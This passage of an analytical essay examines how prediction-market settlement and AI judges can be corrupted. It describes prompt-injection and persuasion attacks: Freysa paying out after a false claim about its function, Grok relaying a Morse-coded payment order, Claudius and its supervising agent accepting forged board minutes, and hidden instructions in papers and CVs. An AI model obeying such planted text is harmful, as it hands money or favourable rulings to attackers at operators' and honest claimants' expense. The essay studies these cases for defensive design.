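Moving the price of Bitcoin takes a lot of money. Changing a physical measurement may take only access to the instrument.

On 6 April 2026, France's weather service, Météo-France, recorded 22°C for Paris on an afternoon that had averaged 18°C. A Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C, according to a CNN report published by KEYT. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded 22°C again on 15 April, while temperatures elsewhere in Paris stayed lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) reports a win of $21,398 that day. Betting volume on the two days was more than double the usual level, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

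Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026), it cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. The hairdryer is a guess that Michigan Public (2026) traces to weather enthusiasts and Polymarket users on online forums, who also suggested a lighter. Michigan Public also reports that the trader later deleted their account. The readings, the winnings and the complaint are well documented, but these reports do not establish who tampered with the sensor, if anyone did, or that a bettor was involved. Engadget found no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings. The sensor has since been moved.

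The contract was especially easy to manipulate because the bet was on the day's highest temperature. A few minutes of warm air can set a daily maximum but would hardly change a daily average. Comparing readings from several stations would also have exposed the outlier.

The market with the edited map, mentioned earlier, was on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket users bet about $1.3 million on it in November 2025, and some stood to make a return of up to 33,000%, according to Ukrainian News. Polymarket relied on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that, at about the time the bet was due to settle, someone edited the map to show a false Russian advance. Polymarket paid the winners, and the edit had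 disappeared by the next morning, according to Responsible Statecraft.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15 November. It does not identify who made the edit, give a motive or mention betting. The theory that someone made the false edit to win a bet therefore rests on the timing and the payout.

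The false advance only had to appear on the map briefly. Under the rules of a similar Myrnohrad contract, reproduced by Struct, the institute's map was the main source, and any loss of control after Russia had captured the specified intersection would not count. The institute now puts a note on the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's version is final. A contract that waited for the final version would have avoided this error.

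### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform run by smart contracts. Customers could borrow against their holdings, which the program valued using prices from other exchanges. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg built a large position linked to Mango's own token, MNGO. Prosecutors alleged that he then drove up the token's price on other platforms. The program valued his position far more highly and let him withdraw about $110 million of other people's assets. As in the Bitcoin contract, the program followed its rules, and the attack worked by changing the price it read.

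A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024 (TRM Labs, *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, 2025). On 23 May 2025 a federal judge in New York overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to hold the trial (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, 2025). He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had failed to prove a false statement (Venable, *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, 2025). The government then had to decide whether to pursue the two vacated charges again (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025).

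The ruling did not declare the scheme lawful. Eisenberg had argued that his actions were legal because the platform's code permitted them. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court did not apply this reasoning to the alleged manipulation on other platforms, and instead judged that conduct by its effect on the wider market. But the acquittal points to a difficulty in relying on fraud law to deter such attacks, because a person who changes a price that a program reads may never make a statement to anyone.

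### Threats against a journalist

News reports settle many bets, so bettors have a reason to influence reporters. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes what happened after he reported for The Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026. Polymarket users had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, a missile that Israel intercepted did not count, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage, so traders who had bet on "No" needed reports that only fragments had fallen.

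The first emails politely asked Fabian for a correction. Then a fake screenshot circulated that showed him agreeing that Israel had intercepted the missile. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance. The acquaintance later admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered that journalist a share of the winnings if Fabian changed the report. Another person threatened Fabian's life in a series of messages, gave details about his family, and said the bettors would lose $900,000 and spend at least as much "to finish you". The same person also said Fabian could end the matter and make money.

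Fabian went to the police and left the report unchanged. He had been frightened enough to consider revising it, he told The Washington Post in an interview described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities. Fabian's account is first-hand evidence of the threats and the offers, but the $900,000 is only the sender's claim. He worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings, and readers might never find out if one did.

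### Reliable reasoning from corrupted evidence

No AI judge ruled in any of these cases, but even a very capable one would also have paid the wrong side if its instructions were to trust the institute's map. With broader instructions, an AI judge could do better than a fixed rule by noticing that other thermometers in Paris had stayed cooler, or by looking for other evidence of a Russian advance on Myrnohrad. Checking more sources helps only if they are independent. Within two days of Fabian's report, one of the people pressing him for a change sent a screenshot of an Indian news site that had quoted it. An AI judge that counted articles might have treated the two as separate confirmation, although both depended on one reporter. A judge that searched social media might instead have accepted the fake email as a correction.

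Adding independent sources raises the cost of corrupting the evidence, but only by a limited amount. Suppose it costs $2,000 to tamper with one thermometer, and a contract settles on the median of five. An attacker who ignores the risk of being caught has to alter three of them, for $6,000, which is still less than the $21,398 the Paris bettor won.

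## How have language models been persuaded to release money or favour a claimant?

In November 2024, developers put a language model called Freysa in charge of a pool of cryptocurrency, told it never to release the money, and invited the public to persuade it to do so. Freysa was an agent, a model connected to software that lets it act, here by making payments. Players paid a fee for each message. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won the whole pool of $47,316.

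The fee started at $10 and rose by 0.78% with each message, to about $450 at the end. The prize pool received 70% of the fees, so it grew with every failed attempt. Players could also study the code and the model's instructions, which were public, as Willison noted in *0xfreysa/agent* (2024).

Some players pretended to be security auditors, and one argued that a payout would build trust between humans and machines. These messages asked the model to break its rule. The winner instead falsely told the model that its function for releasing the prize was for accepting donations. When the winner then offered $100, the model called the function and the software paid out the pool. A stricter rule would probably not have helped, because the model did not treat the call as an outgoing payment. A confirmation step showing the amount and recipient would have revealed the mistake to anyone who checked.

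The developers ran two more rounds of this kind, and players won both, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The second, worth $12,920, was won with a trick similar to the first, even though the developers had already seen that one. In the third, worth $20,843, players had to make the model declare its love, so it is weaker evidence about payments. All three rounds were contests that invited people to try to beat older models, so they can't show how often newer ones would fail.

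### Agents with wallets and shops

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took tokens worth between $155,000 and $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, without stealing a password or key. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request, had created the wallet automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with it. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts and blockchain records, because the attacker's message had disappeared. The attacker sent the wallet a membership token that extended its transfer privileges, then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated the message in a public reply. The translation was a payment order addressed to Bankr's bot, and the bot carried it out.

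Grok arguably acted as a helpful chatbot should in decoding the Morse code, although a more cautious model might have declined to publish a payment order. The more serious fault was in Bankr's software, which accepted a public reply as authority to spend. An earlier version had ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the agent, and have since added a stronger block. An AI judge would have the same weakness if the program holding the money treated any text in the right format as a ruling.

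The attacker returned about 80% of the money, but BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports a dispute over why. A group representing the token's community said he offered to return it only after the group had obtained his personal details. If so, an attacker who hid his identity better might have kept everything. The remaining 20%, roughly $31,000 to $40,000, was still under discussion.

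An earlier theft looked like persuasion but may have been an ordinary break-in. On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker allegedly entered the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts. The operator therefore denied that anyone had manipulated the agent, though The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) left open whether the loss was an exploit or a scam. If the operator is right, a model better at resisting persuasion would not have prevented the theft, because the weak point was access to the dashboard. The operator reported the attacker's addresses to exchanges, according to *Hacker Steals 55 ETH by Exploiting AI Crypto Bot Dashboard*, but these reports do not mention whether any of the money was recovered.

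The largest loss in these cases involved no attack. In February 2026, someone publicly asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $300 for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent had given money to such people before, but a crash had erased its record of what it owned. When it tried to make another gift, it sent its entire holding of one token, worth about $450,000 at market prices, according to its developer's account (pashpashpash, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*). TodayOnChain's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Sends $442K to Beggar* reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. The plea required no technical skill, and a limit on the size of each payment would have stopped the transfer even with the record erased.

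The clearest failures of a model's own judgement come from a test with small sums. In late 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Wall Street Journal journalists deal with an AI shopkeeper called Claudius, as Joanna Stern describes in an article republished by To Vima. Claudius set prices and ordered stock for an office vending machine, and was told to make a profit. Over more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet machine from 1962, and it then announced a period of free goods. When a colleague cited an invented company rule, it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away. The losses passed $1,000, though the newsroom later returned the console.

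Anthropic supplied a newer model and added a second AI agent to supervise it. For a while Claudius refused discounts. Then the first reporter produced forged minutes in which the board suspended profit-making sales and the supervisor's power to approve decisions. Stern thought the minutes were obviously AI-generated, but Claudius passed the claim on to the supervisor, which accepted it, and everything became free again.

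Anthropic had deliberately added no new defences against manipulation, and a company executive told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. The long conversations may also have made it lose track of its instructions. The supervisor's failure is more informative about systems in which one AI judge hears appeals from another. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that, in the company's own offices, the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so an argument that worked on the shopkeeper was likely to work on the supervisor.

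A later purchasing agent from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, did better. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick the agent. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead saying a request was officially approved, and the agent rejected it. But the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, so the agent may have objected to the goods without recognising the forgery. A forged letter asking for something the agent was allowed to buy would have been a better test.

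### Hidden instructions in papers and CVs

Applicants can attack an AI judge without conversing with it by hiding instructions in the document they submit. In *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, Schneier quotes a report of such instructions in 17 academic papers, mostly in computer science, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The instructions, usually one to three sentences long, asked any AI reviewer for a favourable review. They are good evidence that someone wanted to influence a reviewer, but not that any of these papers received a better review as a result.

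Job applications provide much more evidence. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 real CVs from the hiring platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. In a validation test, 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct. If that rate held for all the flagged CVs, about 1,750 of them contained hidden prompts, not counting any CVs the detector missed. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, and links the growth to online videos and free templates.

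Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether the hidden text got anybody hired, for ethical reasons. A person makes the final screening decisions at hireEZ, which limits what an applicant could gain from misleading the model. Some applicants may not have known about the text, because they had downloaded a template that already contained it. The study measures how often people submit such documents, which helps estimate how often an AI judge would face an attack, but it does not measure *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds.

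### Invented facts and generated images

An applicant can also hide a false qualification instead of an instruction. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that this can work more reliably, because many hiring systems sort a CV into fields such as education and experience before scoring it. The sorting step may discard an instruction, but it will copy an invented degree into the education field, where it is scored. A judge that ignored every instruction in a submitted document would still be vulnerable to this, because catching it requires someone to check the degree with the university.

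*ResumeShield* also describes experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed once many did. This makes sense because applicants who all inflate their scores by the same amount stay in the same order. An insurer that pays each claim separately would not be protected in this way, because one claimant's forged evidence doesn't make another's less effective. Its losses would grow with every claimant who learns the method.

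Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens, also judged photographic evidence from people trying to earn money. It offered people around the world $500 each to carry out small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. pashpashpash reports that the agent disqualified three people whose submissions relied on AI-generated images and Google search results. The agent could therefore reject some fakes, but its detection rate is unknown because a successful fake would look like a completed task in its records.

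### The Wharton experiment

The most careful of these tests of hidden instructions is *This is an Excellent Paper*, by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers from SSRN, an online archive. A model graded each paper from 0 to 10, awarding up to two points for each of five qualities, such as structure and use of evidence. The researchers designed the scale to keep ordinary scores near the middle, leaving room for an attack to raise them.

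Each model graded every paper without a hidden instruction and then with six versions of one that asked for full marks. The instruction was either a single sentence or a long, forceful paragraph, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The researchers repeated every combination ten times because a model can give the same paper different scores.

The researchers tested three of the leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the smaller, older GPT-4o mini. The instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across the three leading models, or about a quarter of a point out of ten, and by nearly 20 percentage points on GPT-4o mini. No version of the instructions had more than a slight effect on Claude Opus 4.5, and the effects on GPT-5.2 were too small to matter in practice.

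Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the leading models. A long instruction at the beginning or middle of a research paper raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points, but the same text at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable when the instruction came at the end. Wanjura and colleagues conclude that current leading models "are not trivially exploitable" but that smaller ones remain a significant risk. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker, because GPT-4o mini was the only small model they tested, and it was old.

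*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a larger effect from another experiment, in which a hidden instruction raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The grading prompt contained no protection, so this result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for a carefully built judge. A warning to treat everything in the essay as material for grading, or a separate check for hidden instructions, might have reduced the effect.

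### How much protection does a mostly resistant model give?

An average across attack methods understates what an attacker can do, because the attacker chooses the method. Someone facing Gemini 3 Pro would put a long instruction near the beginning of a long document and avoid the positions where it had no effect. Finding the right method may take some experimenting. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash, from the same family, as a reviewer of academic papers and found that instructions worked best at the end of the document. Wording mattered even more than position. The strongest version came close to determining the score, while weaker ones had much less obvious effects. These estimates are less stable than those for models that gave more papers a low score to begin with, but they show that testing only one weak instruction could be misleading.

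The Wharton experiment used simple instructions written in advance, and nobody revised them after seeing them fail. Wanjura and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks might have larger effects, so their 2.6 percentage points is best read as the effect of an unskilled first attempt.

The average also doesn't show how many decisions would change. Suppose a fund pays $10,000 to every applicant who scores at least 7 out of 10. An average gain of a quarter of a point could mean that one application in four gained a single point, so the hidden instruction would help only applicants already within a point of 7. It could also mean that one application in twenty gained five points. Someone who would otherwise have scored 2 could then get a 5% chance of the grant, worth $500 on average, by pasting in a paragraph.

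Repeated attempts make even a small chance of success dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Freysa resisted 481 of the 482 messages in its first round (99.8%), but the one that succeeded won the whole pool.

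Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the operator or the attacker. A model that ignores a particular instruction once may ignore it every time, so repeating it would gain nothing. But attackers can learn from their own failures and from each other's. Wording that works once may be a reusable attack, one that also works on other cases decided by the same model. The second Freysa round suggests that an attack can be reused even after the operator has seen it.

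How many times someone can try to persuade a model depends partly on the rules of the procedure. An insurer can limit each claim to one set of evidence, whereas the journalists could argue with Claudius for as long as they liked. A job applicant may get only one attempt with each employer but can send the same CV to a hundred employers, some of which may use the same screening model.

It also depends on whether anyone notices the failed attacks. In the Wharton experiment, the leading models mentioned a hidden instruction in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, did so in 0.1%. An operator who relied on the model's written assessment would learn of almost none of the failed attacks. In the inequality from the first section, *d* would be close to zero, and the attacker could try again without paying the penalty *B*.

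A separate detector can raise *d* cheaply. Zhang and colleagues' detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs $0.0001 per CV, or about $20 for their whole collection. But if 13.9% of its flags were wrong, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants had hidden no prompt, and some of the others may not have known about the text in their template. That error rate is acceptable for deciding which CVs a person should inspect, but too high for automatic rejection or fines. Because the detector looks for concealed text, it also would not help against an applicant who openly lists an invented degree.

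## How often do AI judges err when nobody attacks them?

In tests on past forecasting and prediction-market questions where nobody was trying to mislead them, AI judges have been wrong in about 5% to 22% of cases. These mistakes matter for security because an attacker who can predict one can exploit it without having to cause it.

Suppose a model will settle a contract, and anyone can use the model and read its instructions. The event has happened, so "Yes" is correct and "No" trades at three cents. A trader runs the model on the question several times, keeps getting "No", and buys 100,000 "No" contracts for $3,000. If the model makes the same mistake at settlement, the trader collects $100,000. In the inequality from the first section, *K* is small, *p* is close to one, and *B* is probably zero because the trader hasn't tampered with anything.

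An appeal could correct the mistake, but the trader may be able to block the appeal. If overturning an AI judge's ruling required a majority as large as UMA's, a minority of voters could keep a mistaken ruling in place even with too few votes to impose it themselves.

### Kota's test on settled Kalshi questions

Kota tested DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 Nano on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled, drawn from 703 markets that closed after April 2025. The results tables label GPT-5 Nano as GPT-4o. For each question, all three models received the same web sources, up to ten of them, published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. Each answered yes or no and rated its confidence from 0 to 1.

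DeepSeek scored highest of the three models, at 82.42%, and the other two were within about a point of it. Answering "No" every time would have scored 59%. A simple majority vote among the models scored 82.93%, and a vote weighted by confidence scored 83.43%. The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek. Kota calls this lead statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods with each other and with a debate among the models, not with DeepSeek alone.

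Accuracy varied widely by subject. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions, 79.4% of political questions, 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of the 50 questions about companies. Anyone can see a question's subject in advance and use it to roughly predict how likely the vote is to be wrong.

The models' reasoning is a better guide to which questions they will get wrong. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "No" because they had found no report of it. They made a similar mistake about whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, because none of their sources mentioned that he had. A trader who noticed this pattern could look for events that had happened but were hard to confirm online, and buy "No".

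### Why three models did little better than one

Suppose three judges are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when all three err or when exactly two do, and the probability of that is

0.18³ + 3 × 0.18² × 0.82 ≈ 0.006 + 0.080 = 0.086.

If the models erred independently, the majority would therefore be right about 91% of the time. On 1,189 questions it would make about 102 mistakes, 7 of them unanimous and 95 by two votes to one. Kota's majority made about 203, of which 114 were unanimous and 89 were by two votes to one. The number of split mistakes is close to the number expected from independent errors, so almost all the extra mistakes were on questions that all three models got wrong, which no method of counting votes can correct.

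Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a system picking one of its models' answers can be right only when at least one of those models is right. For Kota's three models, this limits accuracy to 90.4%, however the votes are weighted.

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. This overlap helps an attacker even if the operator keeps its choice of model secret. A trader who knows the true answer and sees a public model get it wrong can reasonably expect the hidden judge to make the same mistake.

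Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert correlation into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

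By the same formula, Kota's three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1.7. A designer who used only each model's error rate to decide how many votes a ruling needs would badly overestimate the protection those votes provide.

A large panel can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases, so they could outvote a model that was right.

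### Letting the models debate

Kota also tried a version in which each model answered, read the other two models' anonymised reasoning, and could then revise its answer. This version was right only about 76% of the time. Kota argues that confident but wrong reasoning persuaded models to abandon correct answers.

The revisions don't support this. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. They must therefore have averaged about 76% before they read each other's arguments, six points below their average when working alone. Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent test but lists separate prompts for the debate version, which may have lowered the scores.

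The experiment is better evidence that debate failed to help. On the 187 questions where the models initially disagreed, the final answer was right only about 54% of the time. GPT-5 Nano, whose errors overlapped least with the others', had ten fewer correct answers after debate than before. If debate makes the most independent model conform, it removes part of the reason for having a panel.

### Sending disagreements to humans

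Disagreement between models is a more useful warning. In Kota's independent test, the majority answer was right on 88.34% of the 978 questions where all three models agreed and on 57.82% of the 211 where they split. When the models agreed and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they were right 97.87% of the time, compared with 75.42% when they agreed with less confidence. When they split, confidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

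Kota therefore proposes settling the unanimous, confident cases automatically and sending the rest to people. This would have settled 563 questions, or 47%, with about 12 mistakes. Kota chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so accuracy might be somewhat lower on new questions.

The other 626 questions would need human review. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that careful checking took an expert 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help. At that rate, reviewing all 626 would take about 136 hours. Such review is affordable for large insurance claims but not for thousands of small bets.

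People may also err more independently of each other than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models forecasting events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasters work alone, whereas UMA rewards its token holders for voting with the majority, so a UMA vote may reflect fewer independent opinions than it has voters.

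An attacker could exploit the rule for choosing which cases people see. A forged document that convinces all three models would produce a unanimous, confident ruling, which would be paid without human review. Kota acknowledges that the models' shared search would give all three the same planted source, but suggests that a source that convinced only two of them would trigger a review. Someone who had already bribed the human voters could instead plant contradictory evidence so that the models disagree and the case goes to those voters.

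### What the oracle companies found

Chainlink and UMA have both tested their own AI judges. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. It scored 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Every market in the test had more than $100,000 in trading volume, so the press had probably covered most of the events well. Kota adds that Chainlink did not exclude questions whose answers the model might have seen in training.

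UMA's bot recommends answers to Polymarket questions but cannot settle them. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025), it was right about 78% of the time overall, and about 95% of the time when the company excluded premature and ambiguous cases. An earlier attempt reached about 60%. The 95% figure is of limited use for security because an attacker would look for the ambiguous cases it excludes.

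One of the bot's safeguards would be risky if the bot controlled money. A checking module rejects an answer when the market's live price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite (UMA, 2025). This catches some faulty data, but a trader who pushed the price that far could make the bot reject a correct answer. After repeated failures, the bot would declare the question too early to settle. Because of this check, the bot's accuracy also partly reflects what traders already believed.

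For comparison, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the accuracy of human answers to UMA's oracle at 98.2%. UMA says that 98% of proposals go undisputed, so the accuracy figure may count every undisputed proposal as correct. If it does, it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or thought worth posting a bond to dispute.

### Agreement on disputed markets

Most of these tests include many easy questions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) covers only Polymarket questions that somebody had disputed. The researchers found 558 of these among about 140,000 questions and kept the 259 that had reached a final settlement. Five models with web access answered each question three times, and the researchers compared each model's most common answer with the settlement.

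DeepSeek V3.1 matched the settlement in 89.58% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. Two versions of GPT-4o matched it in 78.38% and 71.43%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the better models are reliable enough to assist human voters but not to replace them.

These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers told the models in the prompt to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing stopped a search from returning later reports of the outcome. The sample may also contain few hard cases. It includes any market with at least one dispute, but a vote requires two disputes, so some of the 259 markets may never have gone to a vote. UMA says that more than 80% of disputes concern timing, and a model can easily answer most of those after the deadline.

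A more basic problem is that a settlement can be wrong. In the minerals market, the correct answer was "No", but a model would have counted as accurate only if it repeated the voters' error. If the settlements of yes-or-no questions are right 95% of the time and a model agrees with 90% of them, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% (if it repeats every false settlement) to 95% (if it repeats none). In cases like the suit market, there may be no correct answer to measure against.

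Agreement with past votes is also a poor test of whether an AI judge would be harder to corrupt than the voters, because a model trained or selected to match those votes could reproduce the corrupt ones.

### Which errors will better models remove?

Kota's three models were already well behind the leading ones when the study appeared in May 2026, so its accuracy figures will soon be out of date. Bosse and colleagues used stronger models on a new set of 1,499 forecasting questions. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question, and the researchers added Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 where the agents disagreed. An expert checked a random sample of 100 and found four errors. From this the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

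Better models explain only part of the improvement over Kota's result. AI agents had written about 14,000 questions and discarded nearly nine in ten, keeping only those that looked clear and easy to settle. The system also answered in January 2026, two weeks to three months after the questions' deadlines, so it had more evidence than a judge ruling within hours of an event would have.

Two of the four errors were on questions the system should have cancelled because the required data did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro alone would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions, and Bosse and colleagues say it tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. Running three copies of one model did not correct this bias. Adding a different model, Claude, helped a little, since it made all five cancellations.

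As models improve, they will probably still share errors, and the errors that remain may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

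Chen reported a similar result in June 2026. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few may have had faulty official answers, which would make every model appear to fail. Newer models may solve many of the rest. Even so, relying on pairwise correlations is risky because they can badly understate how often a whole panel fails at once.

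Better models cannot settle a contract that leaves out essential information. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a certain Claude model would be the "top-ranked AI model" on 30 April 2026. The contract did not name a ranking, and published rankings can disagree, so the outcome depended on which one Kalshi chose. A more capable judge might recognise the gap and decline to rule, but if it had to choose a ranking, a trader who knew which one it usually consulted would have an advantage.

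Operators can't easily identify such contracts in advance. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. A statistical model using information available at launch ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time, but because disputes are so rare, nearly every market it flagged would still be a false alarm. Traders have an easier task because they can wait for a disagreement to appear and need to find only a few profitable cases. They can also focus on contracts about whether a public figure or news outlet will mention a particular word, where the dispute rate is 1.64%.

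## What does it cost to corrupt an AI judge?

A trader who waits for an AI judge to make its own mistake pays for little more than the contracts. Someone who needs a particular wrong ruling may face four costs: the search for an input that works, the fees and lost bonds of each attempt, the false evidence, and the expected penalty. Each differs from the cost of bribing a person.

An attacker searches by trying different wordings, layouts and documents until one misleads the model. A briber has to search too, for someone who has influence and will take money, and anyone approached may go to the police, as Fabian did. Models seldom report an attack. In the Wharton experiment, the leading models almost never mentioned the hidden instructions. An attacker who can run the same model privately can rehearse cheaply without anyone seeing the attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and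 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At that price, reading a 10,000-token claim and writing a 1,000-token ruling costs 12 cents, so a thousand rehearsals would cost $120 plus the attacker's time.

Fees and bonds cost an attacker who is still guessing far more than one who already has an input that fools the judge. Suppose a claimant forfeits a $750 bond whenever the judge rejects a claim. An attacker who succeeds one time in twenty loses an average of 19 bonds, or $14,250, for each wrong ruling obtained, while one who succeeds nine times in ten loses about $83. Delay matters mainly because it limits the number of attempts and gives the operator time to notice them. Someone trying to bribe a human judge pays nothing if the judge refuses, but can hardly make the same person a hundred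 offers.

Corrupting an AI judge usually requires giving it false evidence, whereas a bribed human judge needs none, except perhaps to make the ruling look respectable. The cost of deceiving an AI judge depends on the type of evidence. A chatbot can forge a letter for almost nothing, but tampering with an airport's thermometer requires someone to go there.

The penalties for bribing a person and attacking a model are harder to compare. Unlike a model, a bribed person can confess, testify or blackmail the briber. But the attacker gives the model the text or images that make up the attack, and an operator who keeps those files can search them years later.

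Bribes also tend to rise with the sum in dispute, because a voter who knows that a ruling is worth $1 million can ask for a share. An attacker doesn't have to pay a model a share, so misleading it over $500,000 may cost no more than misleading it over $5,000, unless the operator checks large claims more carefully.

### One search, many claims

An attacker may have to pay for the search only once. Let *F* be its cost and *n* the number of wrong rulings that the attacker obtains with the result. In the symbols of the first section, each wrong ruling then costs on average

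*F*/*n* + (*K* + *dB*)/*p*.

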